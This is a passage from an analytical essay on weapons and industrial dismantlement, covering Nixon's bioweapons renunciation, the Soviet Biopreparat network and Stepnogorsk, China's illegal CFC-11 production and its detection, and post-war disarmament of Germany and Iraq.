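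Diplomacy was one motive. In a declassified letter summarised in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would face difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled. He hoped the government would ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. The United States had signed but not ratified the protocol. State Department historians write that Nixon's announcement was meant to clear the way for the Senate to approve it.

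Officials also doubted the usefulness of the weapons, which acted slowly and depended on the weather, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that an American programme would only encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon that could do the United States great harm.

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. In public he stressed that their effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make. The Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until December 1974, largely because of a dispute over whether it covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam.

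It is unclear how much Nixon gave up by ending the US biological weapons programme. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he ended it just when it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years". The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed many of its former staff, describes a low-priority programme whose weapons never satisfied the military. If she is right, the decision was much easier than giving up nuclear weapons would have been.

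### What the United States kept

At Pine Bluff, between May 1971 and May 1972, the Army destroyed its stocks of germs meant for use against people. The last stocks of crop disease were gone by early 1973. No foreign inspectors watched, and no treaty yet required the United States to let them.

The government converted the laboratories and plants to civilian research. In October 1971 Nixon went to Fort Detrick and handed much of it to the National Cancer Institute. The production buildings at Pine Bluff became the National Center for Toxicological Research, which opened in 1971 to study how chemicals affect health. Both institutions still exist.

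Nixon's written order in 1969 allowed research for defence, including research into offensive germ warfare where the country needed it to work out its defences. The Army's medical institute for infectious diseases, founded earlier in 1969, kept working at Fort Detrick on vaccines against the diseases an enemy might use. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) wrongly describes the decision as an end to all research.

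The United States therefore lost its production lines, its stocks and, as people retired, its experience of turning germs into weapons. It kept laboratories that handled many of the same organisms and a pharmaceutical industry with much general equipment and skill. The defensive laboratories were themselves a risk. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army institute had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

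In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA chemist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory for five years after Nixon ordered the government to destroy such poisons. The amount was too small to matter in war but enough to murder many people. The committee discovered this because it was investigating the CIA for other reasons.

Some people abroad did not believe the programme had ended. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later ran the Soviet germ-weapon plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a trick.

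### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had run its own germ-weapon institutes since the late 1920s. The main ones were at Kirov, Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad). In 1973, a year after Moscow signed the convention, the Communist Party and the government created an organisation called Biopreparat. It brought together some 40 research and production sites, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999). Formally it belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it and a lieutenant general ran it.

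The cover worked partly because much of it was real. Biopreparat managed a civilian biotechnology industry, and its staff developed vaccines, medicines and herbicides alongside the weapons, so any civilian research a visitor saw at one of its institutes would have been genuine.

Biopreparat also had six reserve plants. They stood mostly idle in peacetime and would have started mass production only in what planners called the "special time", a mobilisation for total war. A state with such plants does not need a large stock of weapons, which could spoil, leak or be found by foreign spies. The convention's ban on stockpiling therefore mattered less to Moscow than its ban on development and production, and nobody had the right to inspect those activities.

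Stepnogorsk was one of the six. Builders began work in 1982 behind Progress, a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied the site with heat, electricity and trained workers. Stepnogorsk took over anthrax work from Sverdlovsk, where spores had escaped from a military laboratory in 1979 and killed about 70 people. Specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, but the plant never ran at full capacity.

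### The admission and the visits

The outside world learned most of this from people who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. The American and British governments complained privately, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, but their hosts continued to deny it.

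Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in early 1992 and on 11 April ordered all offensive work to stop. That September Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. The three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and later to military sites, once they had settled the rules.

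Western teams visited several more civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return, including some owned by Pfizer, and by most accounts these visits made the American drug industry more opposed to routine inspections. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the talks lapsed around 1996. No Western inspector has entered the three main military institutes, which were older than Biopreparat and had never depended on it.

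The 1992 statement opened the part of the programme that Moscow had disguised as civilian but left the openly military part closed. Russia could easily have kept a smaller programme there. The failure of the visits does not prove that it did, because a government may refuse access to a military laboratory to protect legitimate secrets, as the United States does with some of its defensive laboratories.

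Soviet sites outside Russia were easier to check, because their new governments had not built them and did not want them. One was Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea where the Soviet army had tested germ weapons in the open air. In 1992 Russia promised to dismantle and decontaminate the site within two or three years. American specialists who visited in August 1995 confirmed that the laboratory was gone and the settlement abandoned. Local people had already carried off equipment the army left behind. In 2002 an American-funded team had to return to neutralise anthrax that the army had buried on the island.

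### Taking Stepnogorsk apart

Kazakhstan inherited the Stepnogorsk plant when the Soviet Union broke up, and first tried to convert it to civilian use. Moscow had planned in 1989 to switch some production lines to human insulin and other civilian products, but funding ended before the work began. In 1993 the Kazakh government turned the plant into a company, Biomedpreparat, which made syringes and a few other goods. The buildings cost so much to heat and maintain that the company's products were too expensive to sell. The state provided about $1 million in support over two years, which was not nearly enough.

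American money came through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Harahan's official history, *With Courage and Persistence*, describes the programme's purpose as helping to safeguard and dismantle vulnerable weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. The programme first paid $2.8 million towards a $5.8 million joint venture with an American firm to make vitamins and antibiotics. The venture failed because Biomedpreparat's supplier cut off its utilities over unpaid bills, and because the partners had signed the contracts before examining each other properly.

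In December 1996 the two governments agreed that the United States would pay to remove the equipment designed for military production. A further contract in September 1998 was worth $1.5 million. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, contractors had dismantled three buildings by September 2000. The US Defense Department dismantled the main production building and the research building in 2006. The work took about ten years, longer than the plant had operated.

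The known sums total only about $5 million. They cover the American share of the failed venture, the 1998 contract and a $750,000 environmental laboratory, but not the first dismantling contract or the work in 2006. American engineers who studied the site in 1997 found that its buildings did not meet international standards for making medicines and would need a large investment to do so. A plant built for germ weapons was therefore harder to convert into a drug factory than the term "dual-use" suggests.

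Most of the staff had left before the dismantling began. When funding from Moscow stopped, many specialists took commercial jobs or left Kazakhstan. By 1998 the company had split its remaining business into seven small firms, which employed 113 people in total, about one-seventh of the 1991 workforce. Kalmykov, in *A Conversion Program Success Story*, describes how the US State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency helped former staff set up a new organisation to sell environmental and commercial analysis. This was a modest success, given that no programme reached hundreds of others. One of the main American aims was to prevent such people from selling their knowledge abroad, and nobody can say how well that worked.

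Kazakhstan finished dismantling the production buildings before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Its president signed the law to join in May 2007, according to NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological*. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had joined the Convention but kept its ability to produce biological weapons.

### Why germ plants are easier to hide and to replace

Biology has no equivalent of the method nuclear inspectors use to account for the uranium in an enrichment plant. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this point in a reply to reviewers of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), published in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Almost everything a germ-weapon programme uses also has medical or industrial uses, so nobody can say exactly when legitimate work turns into weapons work. Weighing stocks would not help much, because living things multiply and a laboratory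 can regrow a destroyed stock from a small sample.

Size also affects how easily outsiders can confirm that a plant has been dismantled. Any visitor could see that France had demolished its huge enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, but a biological plant can be the size of an ordinary factory and stand inside a working industrial complex, as Stepnogorsk did.

The same features shorten rebuilding. A state with a large drug industry already has buildings, equipment and trained microbiologists, so losing one dedicated plant may add little to the time it needs to rebuild, as with a nerve-gas plant in a country with a large chemical industry. In biology, dismantlement can add much time only through its effect on the people with the relevant skills.

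### How far organisation and skill limited the programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence suggests that people were the bottleneck. She interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the large American and Soviet programmes, and also studied those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. All five had access to basic materials, but only the American and Soviet programmes produced working weapons.

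In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of Vector, a Soviet virus institute founded near Novosibirsk in the 1970s. Its director was a well-known smallpox expert and its recruits were able virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. American veterans told her that they had needed about two decades, having started with no one to learn from. Much of this knowledge was tacit and did not carry over well from one organism to another, so a team that failed with one and switched to the next more or less had to start again.

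She blames bad organisation for much of the rest. Soviet officials kept institutes far apart and ignorant of one another's work, the secret police and the party interfered, and some scientists falsified results. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved no more than the American one, despite a 20-year head start. In its last two decades, with many more sites and far more money, it produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered organism. The American programme had more open science, but it suffered from repeated reorganisation and leaders who lost interest.

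Secrecy made all this worse, and the convention seems to have had some effect here even without inspectors. It led states to hide their programmes, so managers chose staff for loyalty, split up teams and avoided asking for outside help. Iraq's programme is the clearest example, although Iraq would have had reasons for secrecy anyway.

Her reviewers in Eden and colleagues mostly accept her argument but raise some difficult points. Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, objects that she never sets a clear test for success. An army wants a weapon with predictable effects that spares its own troops, while someone who only wants to kill many people needs much less. He notes that the Sverdlovsk accident happened when, by her account, the Soviet anthrax weapon was unfinished, yet it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. She replies that a leak is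 not a weapon, and that she counts only agents with a working means of delivery that can cause mass casualties. Her reply settles the definition, but a neighbouring state that felt threatened would probably still agree with Hymans.

Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, another specialist in proliferation, also ask how such a badly run programme managed to make anything. Hymans suggests that its size and fragmentation may have shielded its scientists from Moscow's interference. She answers that some capable directors worked around the system, but that what they learned did not spread. Montgomery adds that an organisation good at creating knowledge may still be bad at passing it on. This matters for dismantlement because her cases are better evidence of how long the skills took to acquire than of how fast a disbanded team would lose them.

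A reasonable first guess is that a capable state would need five years to build a new team with experienced teachers, and longer, perhaps much longer, without them. Defensive laboratories shorten the time, since their staff already know the organisms, though not how to make weapons of them. Her cases all date from the twentieth century. In 2016 Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would still hold given gene editing, and artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Skill is the main barrier to rebuilding, so if new tools replace some of it, that barrier will shrink, and demolishing plants will not restore it.

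### Accusations without inspectors

More than 30 years after Yeltsin's order, governments still disagree about whether Russia carried it out. In its April 2025 compliance report, the American government assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. It has also complained for years that the forms Russia files under the convention do not show whether it destroyed the Soviet programme's weapons and equipment or turned them to peaceful use. Russia denies having a programme. The public versions of the American reports give little evidence, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

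In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, contained a toxin found in South American frogs. They accused Russia of breaking both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, since both cover toxins. Poisoning one prisoner does not require a biological weapons programme, so the case is weak evidence about the military institutes. The five governments reported it to the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the chemical convention. The biological convention has no equivalent body.

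In 2001 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention failed to agree on a draft protocol that would have required governments to declare their most relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defensive work and company secrets. The first objection had some merit, since visitors to a well-run Biopreparat institute might have found only vaccine research. But routine visits can be useful without proving guilt. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that they would disrupt a secret programme and force its managers into still worse ways of working, and she recommends the OPCW's routine visits as a model.

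The one existing remedy, a complaint to the UN Security Council, has worked badly. Russia made the first complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. If another state complained about Russia, Russia would veto an investigation.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he gave no details. The working group of the convention's parties has not yet adopted any measures, and any single government, including Russia's, can block its draft report.

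## The commercial incentive to rebuild: CFCs

CFCs had customers all over the world, and most of them stayed in business after the factories closed. By contrast, nobody outside the Soviet government was waiting to buy the anthrax that Stepnogorsk could have made. Anyone who could sell CFCs for less than the legal substitutes had a reason to start making them again. Some people in China did so after 2012, and scientists didn't report it until about five years later.

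### Buying out the factories

In 1986 the world made 1.07 million tonnes of CFCs, mostly in 24 industrial countries, according to the panel that advises the Montreal Protocol's parties on technology and costs (TEAP 2019). Rich countries had to freeze production in 1989, cut it by three-quarters by 1994 and stop by 1996. Developing countries, which made about 108,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, had to freeze production in 1999 and stop by 2010. Both groups could still make small amounts for asthma inhalers.

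Rich countries closed their CFC factories by regulation. In seven other countries (Argentina, China, India, Mexico, North Korea, Romania and Venezuela), the Multilateral Fund paid for the closures on broadly similar terms. Each country accepted a timetable for cutting production. The Fund paid in instalments, sent independent auditors, and could withhold money if the country missed a target. The payment was final, so a country could not ask for more later.

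Auditors had to confirm that the owner had taken apart the reactor, distillation towers, storage tanks and control equipment, made them unusable for ozone-depleting gases and disposed of them. India had 18 months after a plant's last production to destroy the key parts. Under North Korea's agreement, the Fund would make each payment only after inspectors had verified that a particular plant was closed and dismantled. These terms were much tougher than those North Korea accepted at Yongbyon, where it put the removed equipment in storage.

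The Fund's largest closure agreement was with China. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay it US$150 million over ten years to shut all its CFC factories, according to the environmental news site edie. The first round dismantled 14 plants with a combined capacity of just over 22,500 tonnes a year. In 2004 China accepted a faster timetable. The following year, *Shenzhen leads way in phasing out of ODS* (Chen, 2005) reported a vice-minister's statement that Chinese-made substitutes could meet the country's demand.

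China's last six CFC factories signed an agreement to stop production on 30 June 2007, two and a half years early. Their combined capacity was 122,000 tonnes a year, according to Xinhua's *China honors promise to phase out CFC* (2007). That was more than twice the 47,000-tonne baseline for China's cuts under the Montreal Protocol, so much of the capacity must have been idle, and a limit on output alone would have left it in place.

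The two groups of plants had a combined capacity of about 144,500 tonnes a year, so the Fund paid at most about $1,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, not counting anything extra for the faster timetable. In the late 2010s, a seller offered illegal CFC-11 at $2,200 a tonne, so China gave up the right to make a tonne every year for less than half the later price of a single tonne. The comparison is rough, because $2,200 is a selling price and much of the capacity was idle.

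### Plants that could switch in a week

Demolishing a CFC line does less to prevent renewed production if a similar line is still running next to it. Manufacturers make HCFC-22, a coolant that does less harm to ozone, in much the same equipment as CFCs. Both need hydrogen fluoride, but HCFC-22 starts from chloroform instead of carbon tetrachloride. Before the ban, some companies made both in plants known in the industry as swing plants. To switch, operators emptied the plant, replaced the catalyst and restarted with the other raw material, which took about a week. They often did this during routine maintenance, and the staff needed hardly any extra training.

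HCFC-22 is still a large, legal business because it is also used to make plastics, a use the protocol does not limit. China made about 645,000 tonnes in 2017 on 32 production lines. TEAP estimates that a line making 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could make about 20,000 tonnes of CFC-11, and a modern line perhaps 50,000. Plants that make HFC-32, a newer coolant, could also switch to CFC-11.

The raw material, carbon tetrachloride, was also easy to find. Factories that make chloroform and the solvent dichloromethane inevitably produce some of it, and they may sell it as an ingredient for other chemicals. In 2016 such factories worldwide could have supplied up to 305,000 tonnes beyond what local buyers had already reserved.

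After the last CFC line came down, a large chemical company would therefore have needed about a week to restore production. The chemical weapons test for converted plants would have helped little, because it compares them with ordinary factories, which were themselves the risk. China did promise the Fund to list its HCFC plants every year and make sure none switched to CFCs. It also promised to keep monitoring CFC production on site, but only until 2010.

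### A slowdown in the air

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 52 years on average, so with no new emissions its concentration would fall by nearly 2 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.8 per cent a year, because old foam and equipment were still leaking. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by about 0.5 per cent a year.

Before 2013 the world emitted about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, which kept the annual fall in its atmospheric concentration to 0.8 per cent instead of 1.9. Each tenth of a percentage point therefore corresponds to about 5,000 tonnes, so a slowdown of three-tenths means roughly 15,000 extra tonnes a year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated the increase more carefully as 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

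"An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11" was published in May 2018, although emissions had begun to rise in 2013. A shift in the winds that carry the gas up to the stratosphere can also slow the decline in its concentration, and researchers needed several years of data to show that this was not the main cause. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which meant that the source was in the north. The evidence pointed towards unreported production in eastern Asia.

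Locating the source took another year. On Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, instruments record a spike whenever the wind brings polluted air from a nearby industrial region, and the CFC-11 spikes had grown since 2013. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather models to trace the air to its source. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

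Luck played a part in tracing the emissions to eastern China. Some of the researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. Regular monitoring covers only North America, western Europe and eastern Asia, according to NRDC's *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*. Nobody has identified where the rest of the rise in emissions came from.

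### Foam makers and hidden plants

By July 2018 a campaign group had bought and tested chemicals in China and found 18 companies in ten provinces using CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. The companies made rigid insulating foam or the liquid mixtures used to make it, and foam makers bought the mixtures with the CFC-11 already added.

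Foam makers went back to CFC-11 to save money. From 2013 the protocol began to restrict HCFC-141b, the gas they had adopted in its place, so that gas became scarcer and more expensive. The campaigners thought that China's tighter fire and energy standards for buildings, introduced in 2012, pushed the price up further. A foam maker could return to CFC-11 with the same equipment and slightly different proportions of ingredients. The restrictions on HCFC-141b thus helped to revive demand for CFC-11, which the protocol had already banned.

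The Fund had foreseen part of this problem. The World Bank (2013), which managed much of the Fund's work in China, described a $73 million project to help Chinese foam manufacturers meet their first HCFC target by 2015. But the industry consisted of many small firms, and some evidently used CFCs because they were cheaper.

TEAP's experts examined 22 ways of making the gas and judged two the most likely. One was a large HCFC-22 or HFC-32 plant that had switched to making it. The other was a very small plant that made 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year in batches. Its owner could rent a building, feed the reactor straight from delivery cylinders and take the product away in drums on a small lorry. The gas would be impure, but good enough for foam.

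The panel estimated that illegal factories made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. This is several times the extra emissions because rigid foam traps most of the gas. For every 1,000 tonnes that escape during foam-making, at least 3,000 stay in the foam, so 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions imply at least 52,000 tonnes of production. The panel ruled out an old stockpile as the source, since hardly anyone could store more than a few thousand tonnes, and nobody in 2007 could have foreseen the later shortage.

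Small plants could have made all the gas only if there were at least 20 of the largest size or several hundred of the smallest. TEAP thought this unlikely and suspected that larger plants were involved. But in its final report, it also considered production in HCFC-22 plants unlikely, because governments monitored them, and kept this among the leading candidates only because it was technically easy. The panel never determined who had made most of the gas.

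### Inspection and decline

At a meeting of the protocol's parties in July 2018, China's delegation initially condemned the campaigners' report as "baseless accusations" (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). Officials had checked some of the named companies and found no evidence against nine of them. Yet between August and October the environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies nationwide and found CFC-11 in products from ten. It also found two production sites and 29.9 tonnes of the gas. In November China told the parties that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

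The weakness was partly in the rules. Inspectors had closely watched about 50 licensed producers, but officials had no procedures, equipment or suitable penalties for foam makers going back to CFC-11, because nobody had expected it. In September 2019 the ministry had to clarify that the offence of producing without a permit also covered gases for which no permit was available. China also ran a second national campaign that summer, bought portable detectors, offered rewards to informers and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride.

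The first criminal case involved Minghe Insulation Materials, which had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. The authorities fined the company 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) and confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profits. One employee received a ten-month prison sentence. If the confiscated sum was the whole illegal profit, a firm in Minghe's position would make 1.4 million yuan and, if caught, have to hand over 2.1 million. Ignoring the risk of prison, cheating was profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was less than two in three. China substantially raised the penalties in 2024.

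CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. The world emitted about 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) less in 2019 than in 2018, returning emissions to their level before 2013. Part of the fall was in eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reported that the region emitted about 10,000 tonnes (±3,000) less in 2019 than in a typical year between 2014 and 2017.

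The timing suggests that publicity and inspections worked, but production may already have been shrinking before the scientists published. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, a by-product of making CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016, and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride began to fall in about 2017, although these regional estimates are rough.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019. They expect this to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by up to 3.1 years over Antarctica. The damage would have been much greater if the emissions had continued.

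### Old foam or new gas

The range in that total is wide because instruments in the air measure all the CFC-11 that escapes, including what old foam would have leaked anyway. Finding the illegal share means subtracting that leakage, which nobody can measure worldwide.

TEAP tested whether old foam could account for all the measured emissions. It assumed that north-east Asia had put 280,000 tonnes of CFC-11 into rigid foam, more than half of all the CFC-11 that developing countries had ever reported making, and that all this foam ended up in eastern China. Even then, the timing and amount of the leaks did not match the measurements. The second assumption also overstated how much foam was in eastern China, because China exported millions of refrigerators.

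In 2025 Liu, Duan and colleagues, in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, argued that such calculations had underestimated emissions from old foam. Earlier models gave each type of product a fixed lifetime, often 50 years or more for building insulation. Liu and colleagues let lifetimes vary around an average, which they put at 38 years for some building foam, and allowed for different ways of disposing of the foam. China had put much of its CFC-11 into refrigerators, which people scrap sooner than buildings, and crude scrapping releases more of the gas. On this view, part of the rise came from a wave of old refrigerators being scrapped.

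| Emissions, 2014–2018 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Old foam and equipment, as TEAP estimated | 31,000 (20,000–45,000) |
| Old foam and equipment, as Liu and colleagues estimated | 43,000 (26,000–56,000) |
| All sources, measured in the air | 69,000 (59,000–79,000) |

The new estimate narrows the gap, but even its upper end falls just short of the measurements. In the model, China's emissions from old products rise from 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes a year. That increase is a little under half of the rise that air measurements found in the east of the country. Liu and colleagues also say that they could have matched the measured trend by adjusting lifetimes or disposal losses, so the model provides only weak support for any particular split.

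Leaks from old foam also don't easily explain the sudden fall in emissions. Inspecting chemical factories does not stop old refrigerators from leaking, and the model shows China's emissions from old products dropping by only about 1,000 tonnes between 2017 and 2019. Park and colleagues found a far larger drop in eastern China alone. But another set of air measurements, which Liu and colleagues cite, shows a drop of only about 3,000 tonnes for the whole country, so the size of the fall is also uncertain.

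Liu and colleagues accept that some illegal production took place, as the seized drums and Minghe's purchases show. Their middle scenario assumes 135,000 tonnes over six years, while TEAP's yearly range implies 240,000 to 420,000 tonnes over the same period. Liu's figure fits better with the little that inspectors found, because about a dozen of the largest hidden plants could have made that much. But it is an assumption, and the true amount could be well above or below it. Old foam probably accounts for a good part of the total and a smaller part of the rise.

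### What holds the ban in place

Judging by the evidence inspectors collected, the large licensed plants do not seem to have resumed making CFCs. All three production sites that the Chinese campaigns uncovered were small and hidden. Closing the large plants did nothing to stop people from building these, and auditors who had certified the demolition of a known factory had no reason to look for hidden ones. Atmospheric measurements eventually revealed the new production, but only after enough gas had escaped to change the global average concentration.

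Substitutes are probably the main reason the ban stays in place. The ban and the demolitions applied to every use of CFC-11, but TEAP thought a significant return was likely only in rigid foam. Spray-can makers had switched to hydrocarbons, which are much cheaper than CFCs. Makers of soft foam could buy dichloromethane for 35 to 70 cents a kilogram, while illegal CFC-11 cost $2.20. The illegal use occurred in rigid foam, the only use for which the legal alternative had become scarce and expensive.

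The effect of the trade rules is harder to judge. TEAP found no sign in customs records of large-scale smuggling of CFC-11 or its raw material, although successful smuggling would not appear as seizures. Limits on trade with countries outside the protocol probably helped persuade governments to join, but every country has now joined, so the limits no longer apply to anyone. They also never restricted domestic sales, such as those from a Chinese plant to a Chinese foam maker.

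The Fund's payments gave other governments some influence over China. In July 2018 Japan said it might struggle to maintain its level of support for the Fund if developing countries were still producing CFCs. The Fund had agreed in 2013 to pay China up to $380 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). It would check China's performance before releasing further money. This may help to explain why China moved from denial to mass inspections within weeks. But the closure payments went to the companies that made the gas, and did not change the financial incentives for foam makers choosing which gas to buy.

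Dismantling played a smaller but useful part by removing a large amount of idle capacity that would otherwise have needed monitoring for decades. Anyone who wanted to cheat without a licensed factory had to build a plant and handle hydrogen fluoride, in a process that can corrode through thick metal within hours if conditions change. Small illegal plants may also leak up to 10 per cent of what they make, more than well-run factories do, so they are a little easier to detect from the air. The large companies could still have switched to making CFCs in a week. Quotas, inspections and the risk of losing a legal business probably deterred them more than the demolitions did.

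The 2013 agreement also pays China to retire idle HCFC capacity. But the protocol will still let companies make HCFC-22 as an ingredient for plastics after 2030, so some plants that could switch to CFC-11 will stay open.

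## Dismantlement by consent and by force

China's CFC makers were paid to close their factories under an agreement. Some governments have lost dangerous plants to foreign bombs, or to inspectors they had to admit after losing a war. Force can remove equipment quickly, but it can also strengthen a government's wish to rebuild, and it can end the inspections that would reveal the rebuilding.

### Germany after 1919

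Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 under threat of invasion. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men, at most 4,000 of them officers, and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Only factories approved by the Allies could make arms. An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, with several hundred officers at its peak, oversaw the destruction of about 33,000 guns and gun barrels, nearly 90,000 machine guns and more than four million rifles. The commission also had about 9,000 machines broken up at Krupp's works in Essen.

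The commission left most civilian industry alone. The chemical company BASF had plants that fixed nitrogen from the air for both fertiliser and explosives. The Allies considered closing them, but let them stay open after the company agreed to share its process with France. Krupp switched to making locomotives and lorries, and kept many of its designers.

Other work moved abroad. Krupp bought a large stake in the Swedish arms maker Bofors, where its engineers went on designing guns. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with secret support from the navy, opened an office in The Hague that designed submarines for foreign customers. Under secret agreements with the Soviet Union, German officers trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, and tested poison gas at a third site. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation in December 1926. The control commission left Germany the following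 month anyway, because the Allied governments wanted better relations with Berlin.

When Hitler took power in January 1933, Germany had few modern weapons, but it had the designs, factories and skilled people to build them. It built 368 aircraft that year and more than 5,000 in 1936. Britain accepted a German submarine fleet in June 1935, and the first new boat entered service 11 days later because the shipyards had prepared the parts in advance. Germany invaded Poland a little over six and a half years after Hitler took office.

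A shortage of trained men probably limited German rearmament more than a shortage of machines. The Treaty of Versailles had banned conscription, so most German men who came of age in the 1920s had no military training, and a tiny officer corps had to train an army many times its size. The treaty therefore delayed rearmament and kept Germany weak for more than a decade. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923, the German army did not resist. But the Allies made poor use of the time. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, while his army was still half built, and France did not respond with force.

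### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to that, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and work on the weapon itself had begun by 1987. To enrich uranium, Iraq turned mainly to calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the wartime American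 project had used and later abandoned as inefficient. No outsiders monitored the calutrons, whereas French technicians and international inspectors would have been present at Osirak.

The programme was badly run, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by about 1991. On her evidence, the raid removed a plant of doubtful military value and gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a bomb, which complicates the usual view that it simply set Iraq back. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done without the raid. He was at war with Iran, and he might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to train his scientists.

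### Iraq under inspection

American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The bombing did little damage to Al Atheer, where Iraq meant to design and assemble its weapon. Aircraft can only target plants that planners know about, and Iraq had spent a decade hiding its nuclear programme.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles, along with the plants that made them. Trade sanctions would stay in force until it complied. Iraq accepted because it had lost the war, but it cheated from the start. In June 1991 its guards fired warning shots over inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with calutron parts.

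Inspectors had the main buildings at Al Atheer in Iraq demolished in 1992, and by February 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known bomb-usable uranium from the country. A UN commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. Iraq had described its plant at Al Hakam as an animal-feed factory, but in 1995 it admitted to making biological weapons agents there, and inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996.

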